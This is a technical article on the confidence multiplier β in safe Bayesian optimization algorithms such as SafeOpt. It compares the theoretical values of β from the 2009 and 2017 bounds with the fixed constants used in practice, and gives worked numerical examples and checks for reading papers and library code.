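# Fixed confidence multipliers in safe learning and the theoretical values they replace

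## What the confidence multiplier decides in a safe learning algorithm

Safe learning algorithms search for the best setting of a machine or a treatment by trying settings one at a time, on the condition that no trial does harm. Most of them use a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each untried setting and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The algorithm subtracts β standard deviations from the prediction, where β is the confidence multiplier, and tries the setting only if the result stays above a safety limit. Theorems guarantee safety for particular values of β, which are large and grow with the amount of data. Most users instead fix β at a small constant such as 2 or 3.

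Controller tuning is the standard application. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone by flying it with different parameter values and scoring each flight. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which picks each new experiment using a probabilistic model of the results so far, suits trials that can be run only a limited number of times. But the trials it finds most informative tend to be far from the original controller, and they often make the system fail early in the search. Unsafe trials are also a problem in medicine. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the SafeOpt algorithm and tested it on data from spinal cord stimulation in injured rats, where a bad electrode configuration is often painful and sets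 back rehabilitation.

In safe learning, every trial must respect the safety limits. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from constrained optimization, where the search may break the limits as long as the final answer respects them.

An unknown function f assigns a value to each input x, such as a controller setting. A trial at x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is measurement noise, and every input the algorithm queries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, the safety threshold. The user must also supply a safe seed, one or more inputs known to be safe, because otherwise the algorithm has no input it can safely try first. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the setup to several safety functions separate from performance, since an aggressive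 controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot. Each safety function then gets its own confidence interval, but one function is enough to show how the multiplier works.

### The prediction and its uncertainty

SafeOpt and related algorithms make predictions with Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/(2l²)), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is a length scale. With this kernel, values at nearby inputs are almost equal, and values at inputs several length scales apart are almost uncorrelated.

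After t measurements y, the posterior mean μ and the posterior standard deviation σ at an input x follow from

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the measured inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The user chooses the nominal noise variance λ. The usual theorems assume that the tails of the real noise are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and λ need not equal R².

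With the kernel held fixed, σ depends on where the measurements are taken but not on their values y, so a result far from the prediction does not widen the interval. This means that σ alone is not enough to detect a kernel that describes f badly.

The theorems use the RKHS norm to describe how badly f can behave. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the family of functions that a kernel generates.) Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain that this norm grows when a function is larger or rougher. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f = Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). With k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 10 has norm 10. A function that equals 1 at two inputs whose kernel value is 0.95 can have a norm as low as 1.01, but one that swings from 1 to −1 between the same two inputs has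 a norm of at least 6.3.

The norm and the multiplier are directly related. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free data, σ(x) equals the largest error the posterior mean can make at x over all functions of norm 1. For functions of norm up to 10, the largest error is therefore 10σ(x), so an interval of two standard deviations can miss the true value by a wide margin. Noise requires a further allowance.

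### One round of SafeOpt

Each round of the 2015 algorithm runs as follows.

1. For every input, compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) from the data so far, and intersect it with the interval from the previous round. Call the ends ℓ(x) and u(x). Intervals at the seed start out as everything from h upwards.
2. Build the safe set. An input x′ enters if some input x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where L is a Lipschitz constant, an assumed cap on how fast f can change per unit of distance.
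3. Mark the possible maximizers: safe inputs whose upper bound u(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. Mark the expanders: safe inputs x for which a true value as high as u(x) would bring at least one new input into the safe set.
5. Among the maximizers and expanders, query the input with the widest interval.
6. Add the measurement to the data and recompute μ and σ.

The multiplier sets ℓ and u, so it affects every choice in this list. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues later split the run into a stage that only expands the safe set and a stage that only optimizes, and tested the method on patients with spinal cord injuries (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2018). They certify safety in the same way.

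The Lipschitz constant L is also unknown, and many implementations drop it. In the 2015 variant by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the algorithm treats an input x as safe when its own lower bound satisfies μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. To find expanders, it adds a hypothetical measurement u(x) at a safe input, recomputes the lower bounds, and checks whether any new input passes. The Python library SafeOpt uses the confidence intervals directly when the Lipschitz constant is unset. Without L, there is one less parameter to choose, but safety depends entirely on β and the Gaussian process.

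### Too small and too large

Suppose an input has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and the threshold h is 0. With a multiplier of 1, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the direct variant admits the input. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the variant rejects it. The decision changes at a multiplier of (μ − h)/σ, about 1.67. If the true value is −0.05, it lies within two standard deviations of the prediction and is not unusual under the model, yet the algorithm with a multiplier of 1 classifies the input as safe and may run the harmful trial.

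The opposite mistake affects how far the safe set can spread. Suppose the seed has a true value of 1, the threshold is 0, and the user has chosen a squared exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01. The table shows how far from the seed, in length scales, the direct variant accepts inputs after one measurement of exactly 1, and in the limit of infinitely many measurements at the seed.

| Multiplier | Reach after one measurement | Reach after unlimited measurements |
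| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 10 | none | 0.10 |

With a multiplier of 10 and one measurement, the lower bound at the seed is 0.990 − 0.995 = −0.005, so even the seed fails the test. The 2015 algorithm keeps it anyway, because its interval there starts at h. Repeating the measurement helps little, since it removes the uncertainty about the seed but leaves nearly all of the uncertainty about its neighbours. If the inputs form a grid with steps wider than a tenth of a length scale, the seed remains the only safe input however long the run lasts. Multipliers of 10 or more are not unusual, because the classical theorems never prescribe a value below the assumed norm of the function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) warns that conservative bounds can prevent exploration completely.

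A multiplier that is too large is easier to notice than one that is too small. If the algorithm never leaves its seed, the user sees within a few trials that it is useless. A multiplier that is too small makes the search look better, with a larger safe set and faster progress, until a trial goes wrong. This probably explains much of the drift towards small constants.

A multiplier is also hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. Multiplying both the kernel and λ by 4 leaves μ unchanged and doubles σ, so β = 2 under the old kernel gives the same interval as β = 1 under the new one. Two studies that both report β = 2 may therefore use very different margins.

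### What the safety proof needs

The proof rests on a single event. In the notation of Fiedler and colleagues, the intervals must satisfy

P[ ℓₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for all inputs x and all steps t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability the user accepts for the whole run. "For all" sits inside the probability. A statement that each interval, taken alone, contains the true value with probability 99% is much weaker, because the algorithm consults many intervals at every step and a single wrong one can be enough to let an unsafe input through.

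When this event holds, every query is safe. The seed is safe by assumption. Any other point x′ enters the safe set only if some x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Under the event, f(x) ≥ ℓ(x), and the Lipschitz constant gives f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) ≥ h. The algorithm queries only members of the safe set, so the probability of an unsafe query during the run is at most δ. In the variant without L, x enters the safe set only if ℓ(x) ≥ h, so f(x) ≥ ℓ(x) ≥ h.

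In the proof, the multiplier only serves to make the confidence intervals wide enough to contain the true function with high probability. It cannot correct for a wrong Lipschitz constant or an unsafe seed.

Valid intervals are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A bound violation occurs when f leaves its interval at some input and step, while a safety violation occurs when the algorithm queries an input with f(x) < h. A bound violation does not cause a safety violation if f rises above its upper bound, or if f falls below its lower bound at an input the algorithm never queries. A run without safety violations therefore does not show that the intervals were valid. In the 2015 algorithm, each interval lies inside the previous one, so a true value that falls outside once stays outside for the rest of the run.

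### Probability over noise or over functions

In the frequentist reading of the formula above, f is fixed but unknown, and the probability is over the measurement noise. With δ = 0.01, if an engineer repeated the whole tuning run on the same robot many times, at most about one run in a hundred would contain a bound violation. This holds for every function whose norm is within the assumed limit.

In the Bayesian reading, f is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, so the 1% failure probability is an average over functions as well as noise. Some functions may therefore lead to failure in nearly every run, provided the prior makes them rare.

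Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved results both for functions drawn from a Gaussian process and for functions of bounded RKHS norm, and pointed out that neither result contains the other. When the function space is infinite-dimensional, a draw from a Gaussian process has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than functions with finite norm. A guarantee for functions of bounded norm therefore does not cover the functions that the prior generates. On a finite set of inputs, this difficulty disappears for the usual rich kernels because every function then has a finite norm, as Sui and colleagues noted in 2015, but the size of that norm is still unknown.

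The 2015 SafeOpt paper describes f as a sample from a Gaussian process, but its safety theorem concerns a fixed function of bounded norm, and the theorem is what matters when assessing a safety claim. This frequentist guarantee is more useful for one particular robot or patient because it does not depend on how typical that robot or patient is. However, it requires a bound on the function's norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, call a tight bound notoriously difficult to obtain in practice. They give up the worst-case guarantee and instead use a model of random functions from which they can sample. They tuned a real Furuta pendulum (an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm) this way without a safety violation, but their guarantee depends on the assumption that the pendulum's reward and constraint functions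 resemble the sampled ones.

### β and its square

Papers use β for different quantities. Srinivas and colleagues and the 2015 SafeOpt paper write the interval as μ ± β^(1/2)σ, so their β is the square of the multiplier. The later papers by Sui and colleagues, Berkenkamp and colleagues, and Fiedler and colleagues write it as μ ± βσ. A value of β = 4 therefore means two standard deviations in the first group and four in the second, and the only reliable way to tell which is meant is to check how the paper defines its interval.

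The norm bound B is also defined inconsistently. In the older convention, B limits the squared norm, so a function of norm 10 needs B = 100. The 2018 paper uses both conventions. Its formula for β treats B as a bound on the norm, while its first theorem assumes that the squared norm is at most B. For a norm of 10, putting the squared value into that formula gives a multiplier far larger than necessary, which is wasteful but safe. For a norm of 0.5, the squared value is 0.25, and the interval is too narrow.

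## Computing the multiplier that the classical theorems require

SafeOpt's confidence intervals come from research on optimization without safety limits. Srinivas and colleagues set out to prove that GP-UCB, an algorithm that always queries the input with the highest upper bound, finds good inputs quickly. Their proof required a multiplier large enough to keep the function inside its intervals, and SafeOpt's safety proof also requires this. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) later derived a much smaller multiplier in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. According to the 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues, the original SafeOpt paper used the older formula, and most later analyses use the newer one.

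Both formulas contain the information gain γ, which the user has to compute or bound first.

### Information gain

Suppose for a moment that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with variance λ. Measuring f at t inputs with kernel matrix K then reduces the uncertainty about f by ½ ln det(I + K/λ), the mutual information between the function and the measurements. The information gain is the largest reduction that any choice of t inputs can achieve:

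γₜ = max over t inputs of ½ ln det(I + K/λ)

The random function serves only to define this number. The theorems for fixed functions use γ without assuming that f is random.

The same quantity is a sum over measurements, ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²(xₛ)/λ), where σ(xₛ) is the posterior standard deviation just before the measurement at xₛ. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, the first measurement contributes ½ ln 101 = 2.31. A second measurement at the same input adds only 0.34, while one at a distant input adds another 2.31. Twenty measurements give 3.8 if they are all at one input and 46.2 if the inputs are far apart. For any kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, t measurements give at most (t/2) ln(1 + 1/λ), because the determinant of a covariance matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries. This bound is 46.2 for twenty measurements at λ = 0.01.

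In a bounded domain the gain cannot keep growing at this pace, because the domain contains only a limited number of uncorrelated inputs. If it consists of 20 uncorrelated inputs, the gain is largest when the measurements are spread evenly, and it equals 10 ln(1 + t/(20λ)). That is 46.2 after 20 measurements, 69.1 after 200 and 92.1 after 2,000. Smooth kernels on a continuous domain behave similarly, except that the number of effectively uncorrelated inputs rises slowly with t, because more data can resolve finer detail.

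The growth rate depends on the kernel. Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter ν. Small values describe rough functions, and the kernel approaches the squared exponential as ν grows. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors for both the Matérn and squared exponential kernels. The table compares their rates with the original rates for inputs in d dimensions and a fixed λ.

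| Kernel | Upper bound in the original 2009 analysis | Sharp rate (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential | (ln t)^(d+1) | (ln t)^(d+1) / (ln ln t)^d |
| Matérn | t^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · ln t | t^(d/(2ν+d)) |

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, the exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.29. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) had already obtained the smaller exponent, up to a logarithmic factor, in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*. Their proof assumes that a single constant bounds all the kernel's eigenfunctions (the functions from which the kernel is built). Janz and colleagues know of no proof that either kernel satisfies this assumption, and their own argument doesn't need it. They also define information gain without the factor ½, so their values are twice those used here.

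Rates like these do not give a value of γ, because they leave out constants that depend on the length scale and the domain. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) object in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that such results are of no use for most control applications, where an engineer needs a concrete number for a finite data set.

The ceiling (t/2) ln(1 + 1/λ) on γ works well for short runs, but for longer runs on a finite grid of inputs, a greedy computation usually gives a better bound. Finding the best t inputs exactly is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that the user can come close by repeatedly picking the input with the largest σ and updating σ as if a measurement had taken place there. The resulting gain is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum, so dividing it by 0.63 gives a valid upper bound on γ. Since σ does not depend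 on the measured values, the user can compute this bound before the first trial. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) notes that when the noise variance differs between inputs, the user can enter the smallest variance everywhere, which can only raise the result.

Vakili and colleagues also give an explicit bound. For a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1 and any whole number m,

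γₜ ≤ (m/2) ln(1 + t/(mλ)) + r·t/(2λ)

where r bounds the part of the kernel that its m leading eigenfunctions miss. The first term is the calculation for 20 uncorrelated inputs, with m in place of 20. The user can try several values of m and keep the smallest result. But r contains the constant that bounds the eigenfunctions, so this formula depends on the same unverified assumption, and a safety claim should not rest on it unless the user has checked the assumption for the kernel and domain in question.

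### When the function is a draw from the prior

If f really is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, the kernel is correct and the noise is normal with variance λ, the multiplier does not involve γ. For a finite set D of |D| inputs, Srinivas and colleagues use

β = √(2 ln(|D| π² t² / (6δ)))

at step t, when the algorithm has t − 1 measurements. The proof takes a few lines.

1. Fix a step t and an input x. Given the data, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
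2. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2).
3. By the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, some input fails at step t with probability at most |D| exp(−c²/2).
4. Choose c so that this equals 6δ/(π²t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the failure probabilities of all steps add up to δ.
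5. Solving for c gives the formula.

Inside the logarithm, |D| accounts for checking many inputs, π²t²/6 for checking at every step of a run with no fixed end, and 1/δ for the required confidence. The multiplier grows slowly with all three. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, it is 4.4 at step 1 and 6.9 at step 1,000. Going from a thousand inputs to a million raises the value at step 1 only to 5.8. The paper's own synthetic experiment used 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, and its search improved when the square of the multiplier was divided by 5, which makes the multiplier about 2.2 times smaller.

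Step 1 of the proof holds for any algorithm, including one that chooses inputs based on earlier results, because the posterior given the data does not depend on how the inputs were chosen.

An algorithm that tests only the lower bound of the input it is about to query can drop the factor |D| as well. That input is fixed given the data, so the proof needs no union bound over inputs. Srinivas and colleagues prove the corresponding lemma for queried points, with multiplier √(2 ln(π²t²/(6δ))). For δ = 0.1, it rises from 2.4 at step 1 to 5.8 at step 1,000. This multiplier is large enough for the safety guarantee of the SafeOpt variant that uses no Lipschitz constant, provided that f is drawn from the prior. The original algorithm also relies on the bounds of neighbouring inputs, so it needs the larger value.

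For a continuous domain, the paper replaces D by a grid that becomes finer at every step, which adds a term proportional to the dimension d under the square root. The proof requires a kernel whose sample functions are smooth, such as the squared exponential or a Matérn kernel with ν > 2. It is designed to bound the loss from suboptimal queries, so its intervals cover f at the grid points and the queried points, with a small additional allowance needed elsewhere. A user who wants a valid interval at every input has to add that allowance.

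### When the function is fixed: the 2009 formula

For a fixed function whose RKHS norm is at most B, the result of Srinivas and colleagues, written in terms of the multiplier and the norm itself, is

β = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ))

In the paper's squared notation, the expression under the root is 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ). The theorem assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound and that the user sets λ to the square of this bound. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it.

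The proof tracks Z, the squared norm of the error μ − f. This norm combines the RKHS norm with the misfit at the measured inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error at any input x is at most σ(x)√Z, so one bound on Z covers all inputs and the formula no longer contains |D|.

Before the first measurement, Z is at most B². Noise can then raise it through two terms. The first is never more than about 2.9γ. The second is a sum of random terms with mean zero, each of which may depend on all earlier steps, because the algorithm uses past noise when it chooses the next input. Freedman's inequality, a tail bound for such sums, bounds the second term. Half of β² is allowed for this random sum and half for everything else, so B² has a factor of 2.

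The 300 and the cubed logarithm come from how the proof applies Freedman's inequality. Its final step needs β² to be at least 144γ ln(t²/δ) and at least (8/3)² ln²(t²/δ). The theorem uses a single expression larger than both of these bounds.

### When the function is fixed: the 2017 formula

Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced Freedman's inequality with a sharper tool and arrived at

β = B + R√(2(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

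for the interval after t measurements. Here R limits only the tails of the noise, so normal noise qualifies, and so does noise that has mean zero and never exceeds R in size.

The formula follows from splitting the error of μ into two parts. The first is present even without noise, because the prediction formula pulls the posterior mean towards zero, and it is at most Bσ(x). The second comes from the noise and is at most σ(x)/√λ times √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε), a measure of the total noise in which ε is the vector of noise values. The paper's main technical result bounds this measure at all steps simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the algorithm chooses its inputs adaptively.

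Under the square root, the information gain accounts for noise that can push the prediction in many independent directions, and ln(1/δ) accounts for the required confidence level. The 1 bounds the effect of setting λ = 1 + 2/T in the proof, where T is the planned length of the run. There is no separate term in t because the proof considers the first moment at which the bound fails, instead of adding up failure probabilities over the steps.

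According to Fiedler and colleagues (2024), the theorem requires λ > 1, or λ ≥ 1 if the kernel is positive definite. Chowdhury and Gopalan's own statement is slightly stricter, since for λ = 1 it requires the kernel matrix of the collected data to be positive definite, which fails as soon as the algorithm queries an input twice. In their experiments, Chowdhury and Gopalan set λ = R², with R² equal to 1% of the function's range. For functions with an ordinary range, this λ is far below 1, so their theorem does not apply.

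### The running example

In this example, the function has RKHS norm 10, the kernel satisfies k(x, x) = 1, the noise never exceeds R = 0.1, and δ = 0.01. The algorithm has made 20 measurements at inputs so far apart that the kernel matrix is the identity. Setting λ = R² = 0.01 matches the noise.

With an identity kernel matrix, the prediction at a measured input depends only on the measurement made there. The posterior mean is y/(1 + λ), and the variance σ² is λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01, σ is 0.0995, and for λ = 1 it is 0.71.

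In the 2009 formula, γ is 46.2, and ln(20/0.01) is 7.60, with a cube of 439. The second term under the root is 300 × 46.2 × 439, or about 6.1 million, and the norm adds 200. The multiplier is therefore about 2,470. (The theorem, read strictly, pairs 20 measurements with t = 21, which raises the multiplier to 2,550.)

Setting λ = 1 in the 2017 formula lowers γ to 10 ln 2 = 6.93, so the multiplier is 10 + 0.1 × √(2 × (6.93 + 1 + 4.61)) = 10.5. The paper's choice of λ = 1.1 gives almost the same multiplier.

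| Rule | λ | Multiplier | σ at a measured input | Half-width there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw from the prior, 1,000 inputs | 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.0995 | 0.60 |
| Fixed function, 2009 formula | 0.01 | 2,470 | 0.0995 | 245 |
| Fixed function, 2017 formula | 1 | 10.5 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.0995 | 0.20 |

The first row is there for comparison only, since it makes a different assumption about f.

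If f has norm 10 and k(x, x) = 1, then |f(x)| never exceeds 10, so the user knows before taking any measurement that f(x) lies between −10 and 10. At an input where the algorithm has just measured f with an error of at most 0.1, the 2009 formula returns an interval about 25 times as wide as this initial range.

The 2017 interval is narrower than the trivial one but still too wide to certify safety. Suppose the safety threshold is 0. After one measurement y, the lower bound is y/2 − 7.4, so y would have to be at least 14.9 for the input to pass. No measurement can exceed 10.1, so the algorithm cannot certify any of the 20 inputs it has measured. With the fixed multiplier of 2 and λ = 0.01, a measurement of 0.21 is enough.

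### Where the gap comes from

Most of the excess in the 2009 formula comes from looseness in the proof. The norm has almost no effect, since setting B to zero would change the multiplier by less than 0.1. The conditions used in the proof require β² to be about 70,000, but the published formula gives 6.1 million. Using the conditions directly would give a multiplier of 265 and a half-width of 26, which is still wider than the trivial interval. The convenient form of the published expression therefore makes the multiplier 9 times larger. Much of the remaining excess comes from Freedman's inequality and its constants.

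Although the 2017 formula has small constants, its half-width is 37 times that of the fixed multiplier. A factor of 7.1 comes from σ. With λ = 1, the Gaussian process models the measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1, ten times the true noise bound, so it gives the measurements little weight. The remaining factor of 5.2 is the ratio of the multipliers, 10.5 to 2, and B accounts for 10 of the 10.5.

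The user can avoid the penalty on σ by multiplying the kernel by 100 and setting λ = 1. The posterior mean is the same as with the original kernel and λ = 0.01, but the theorem's condition on λ now holds. Under the larger kernel, the function's norm falls from 10 to 1, and σ at a measured input is 0.995. The information gain returns to 46.2, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × √(2 × (46.2 + 1 + 4.61)) = 2.02 and the half-width is 2.0. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume k(x, x) ≤ 1 throughout, but they need this for their results on the speed of optimization, and the proof of the confidence interval does not use it. In the original units, the rescaled multiplier is 20.2, which is the fair figure to compare with a fixed multiplier of 2 at λ = 0.01.

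The norm term B now contributes 10 to the 20.2, and the noise term contributes 10.2. Without γ the noise term would be 3.3, so the information gain adds about 7. Using the worst-case gain does not inflate the multiplier in the running example, because the 20 inputs are as spread out as they can be and the actual gain equals the worst case. A real SafeOpt run expands outwards from a seed and queries many neighbouring inputs, so its actual gain can be far below the maximum. In the extreme case, with all 20 measurements at one input, the actual gain is 3.8, and a noise term based on it would be 4.3 instead of 10.2. The log-determinant bound permits this smaller term because it computes the gain from the data collected.

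Some dependence on the information gain is unavoidable. In 2020, Vakili and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the 2017 interval could be improved, and they named the adaptive choice of inputs as the main obstacle. The analysis is much easier when all inputs are fixed in advance, because the noise cannot then influence where the next measurement goes. According to Janz and colleagues, a lower bound that Lattimore proved in 2023 shows that the dependence cannot be removed in general when inputs are chosen adaptively. A constant multiplier therefore cannot keep a worst-case guarantee in general as the data grow. But the required multiplier can grow slowly. In the domain of 20 uncorrelated inputs, the rescaled multiplier rises from 20.2 to 24.0 as the number of measurements increases from 20 to 2,000.

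The contribution of B is also unavoidable, though only away from the data. For example, f could be a single bump of height 10 centred at an input x far from all 20 measurements. This function has norm 10 and is zero at every measured input, so the measurements contain only noise. At x, the posterior mean is 0, σ is 1 and the error is 10, so any multiplier below 10 fails for this function.

At the measured inputs, the same B is far larger than necessary. The error there is (λf(x) − ε)/(1 + λ), which for λ = 0.01 is at most (0.1 + 0.1)/1.01 = 0.198. A fixed multiplier of 2 gives a half-width of 0.199, which is just wide enough. Because the theorems use one multiplier for all inputs, the value required far from the data also widens the intervals where the algorithm has already measured. However, at the unmeasured inputs, which a safe learning algorithm has to judge before it tries them, a fixed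 multiplier of 2 can be too small by a factor of five.

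## Finding out which multiplier an implementation uses

Papers on safe learning often prove a safety theorem for one multiplier and run their experiments with another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does so openly. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to an agent that moves through an unknown environment and must always keep a safe way back. The safety theorem uses the 2009 formula, but the experiment, with a simulated Mars rover, fixes β at 2. Terrain height is modeled with a prior standard deviation of 10 m and measurement noise of 0.075 m, so a single measurement gives an information gain of 4.9. By the last of the 525 iterations, the formula applied to this height model gives a multiplier of at least 600, whatever failure probability the user accepts.

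To judge an experiment's safety claim, a reader needs to know the number that multiplied σ during the run. The reader can usually find it with the following checks.

1. Write down the interval in the theorem, and note whether it multiplies σ by β or by √β.
2. Search the experiments section and the appendix for a second value, which often follows words such as "in practice" or "less conservative".
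3. Open the configuration file and the line of code that creates the algorithm. If neither sets a value, the run used the library's default.
4. Follow the value to the line that computes the lower bound, and check whether the code takes a square root on the way.
5. Record the kernel variance, the length scales and λ, and check whether the code refits any of them during the run.
6. Compare the safety threshold and the rule for the safe set with those in the theorem.

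The rover experiment shows why the fourth check matters. Turchetta and colleagues write the interval as μ ± √β σ, so β = 2 means a multiplier of 1.41. Fiedler and colleagues, who write the interval as μ ± βσ, list the same experiment under a multiplier of 2. The rover's search stops at an accuracy of β times the noise standard deviation, which favours 2 because this is a natural choice if β is a number of standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is correct, the true value at a given input falls below the lower bound with probability 2.3% for a multiplier of 2 and 7.9% for 1.41. SafeMDP's *API Documentation* lists beta as an optional argument without defining it, so the multiplier can be confirmed only from the source code.

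### What the library call sets

Many users get their multiplier from a library. The Python library SafeOpt sets beta to 2 by default and applies it to σ without a square root, so code that leaves beta unset uses two standard deviations. Searching the code for "beta" can miss a changed value, because Python also accepts arguments by position. Beta is the fifth argument of the main class. In SafeOptSwarm, a version for problems with more parameters, it is the fourth and also defaults to 2.

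SafeOpt accepts the multiplier as a constant or as a function of the time step, which it defines as the number of measurements. A user can therefore enter a growing schedule from a theorem. A multiplier that depends on the measured inputs takes slightly more work, because the function receives only the time step and must read the data from the Gaussian process object. According to SafeOpt's README, the package is no longer actively maintained, so the default of 2 is unlikely to change.

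An argument named beta can have opposite effects in different libraries. SMAC, a library for tuning the settings of algorithms and not for safe learning, has a *confidence bound* function that uses the multiplier √(2 ln(|D|t²/β)), where |D| is the number of input dimensions, not the number of inputs. Its beta takes the place of the failure probability δ in the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues. With two dimensions and t = 20, raising beta from 1 to 2 lowers the multiplier from 3.7 to 3.5, whereas in SafeOpt the same change doubles the width of the interval. An engineer who copies a value of beta from one package to the other will therefore get a very different interval.

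### Kernel settings, noise and threshold

The same multiplier can be cautious in one implementation and reckless in another, because σ depends on the kernel and on λ.

The most important thing to check is whether the implementation refits the kernel. Many implementations of Bayesian optimization re-estimate the kernel variance and length scales as data arrive. If a refit lowers the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, intervals far from the data become half as wide, so β = 2 now gives the width that β = 1 gave before. The norm bound B also loses its meaning, because it refers to one particular kernel. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the family generated by a squared exponential kernel at one length scale but not at another. After a refit, the function may therefore have no finite norm, in which case the theorems give no valid multiplier. In code that uses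 SafeOpt, the optimize method of GPy, the package that supplies the Gaussian process, refits the kernel, while SafeOpt's own optimize method only picks the next input.

An inflated λ has a more local effect. In the running example, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.04 increases σ at a measured input from 0.0995 to 0.196, so a multiplier of 2 gives an interval about as wide as a multiplier of 3.9 gives with λ = 0.01. Far from the data, σ is 1 with either λ. Since safe learning depends on judging inputs before trying them, an inflated λ adds little protection at untried inputs, where it matters most. It also pulls the posterior mean further towards zero, which is cautious only if zero lies below the safety threshold.

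The drone experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues shows how much these settings can matter. They used a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and a length scale of 0.05 for both controller gains, on a grid of 10,000 gain combinations. They set the prior standard deviation to 5% of the initial controller's score, the noise standard deviation to 10%, and the threshold 5% below that score. In units of the prior standard deviation, the seed lies 1 above the threshold, and λ is 4. After one measurement that returns the seed's true value, the posterior mean is 0.2 above the threshold and σ is 0.89. With β = 2 the lower bound is 0.2 − 1.79 = −1.59, so the seed fails the published safety test. It would take 20 such measurements at the seed to pass. In the actual experiment, however, the algorithm spread its 30 evaluations over a wide range of gains, so the settings in the run probably differed from those in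 print. Finding out how cautious β = 2 was in that experiment would require inspecting the code and the logs.

Some of the safety margin may come from outside the confidence interval. The rover fails on slopes steeper than 30°, but Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25°. Over a one-metre step, this adds a margin of 0.11 m of height, or about 1.5 times the noise standard deviation. The theorem uses the Lipschitz constant to extend safety from one state to its neighbours, but in the experiment they used the confidence intervals alone to determine which moves are safe. A run without safety failures therefore tests the multiplier together with the stricter threshold and the different rule.

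Studies also differ in which quantity must stay above the threshold h. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) requires the noisy measurement y, rather than the true value f, to stay above h. An interval for f leaves out the noise of the next measurement, so even a valid one would not guarantee safety under this definition.

### The published values

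The practice of shrinking the theoretical multiplier is older than safe learning. Srinivas and colleagues tested GP-UCB on 30 random functions for 1,000 iterations each, using the schedule for functions drawn from the prior. After cross-validation, they divided β, the square of the multiplier, by five, so the multiplier rises from 2.0 at the first step to 3.1 at the last, instead of from 4.4 to 6.9. GP-UCB has no safety limit, and a multiplier that is too small only reduces its reward, so the result is not evidence that intervals of this width contain the function often enough for safety. Even so, most of the constants that safe learning researchers later chose fall in the same range.

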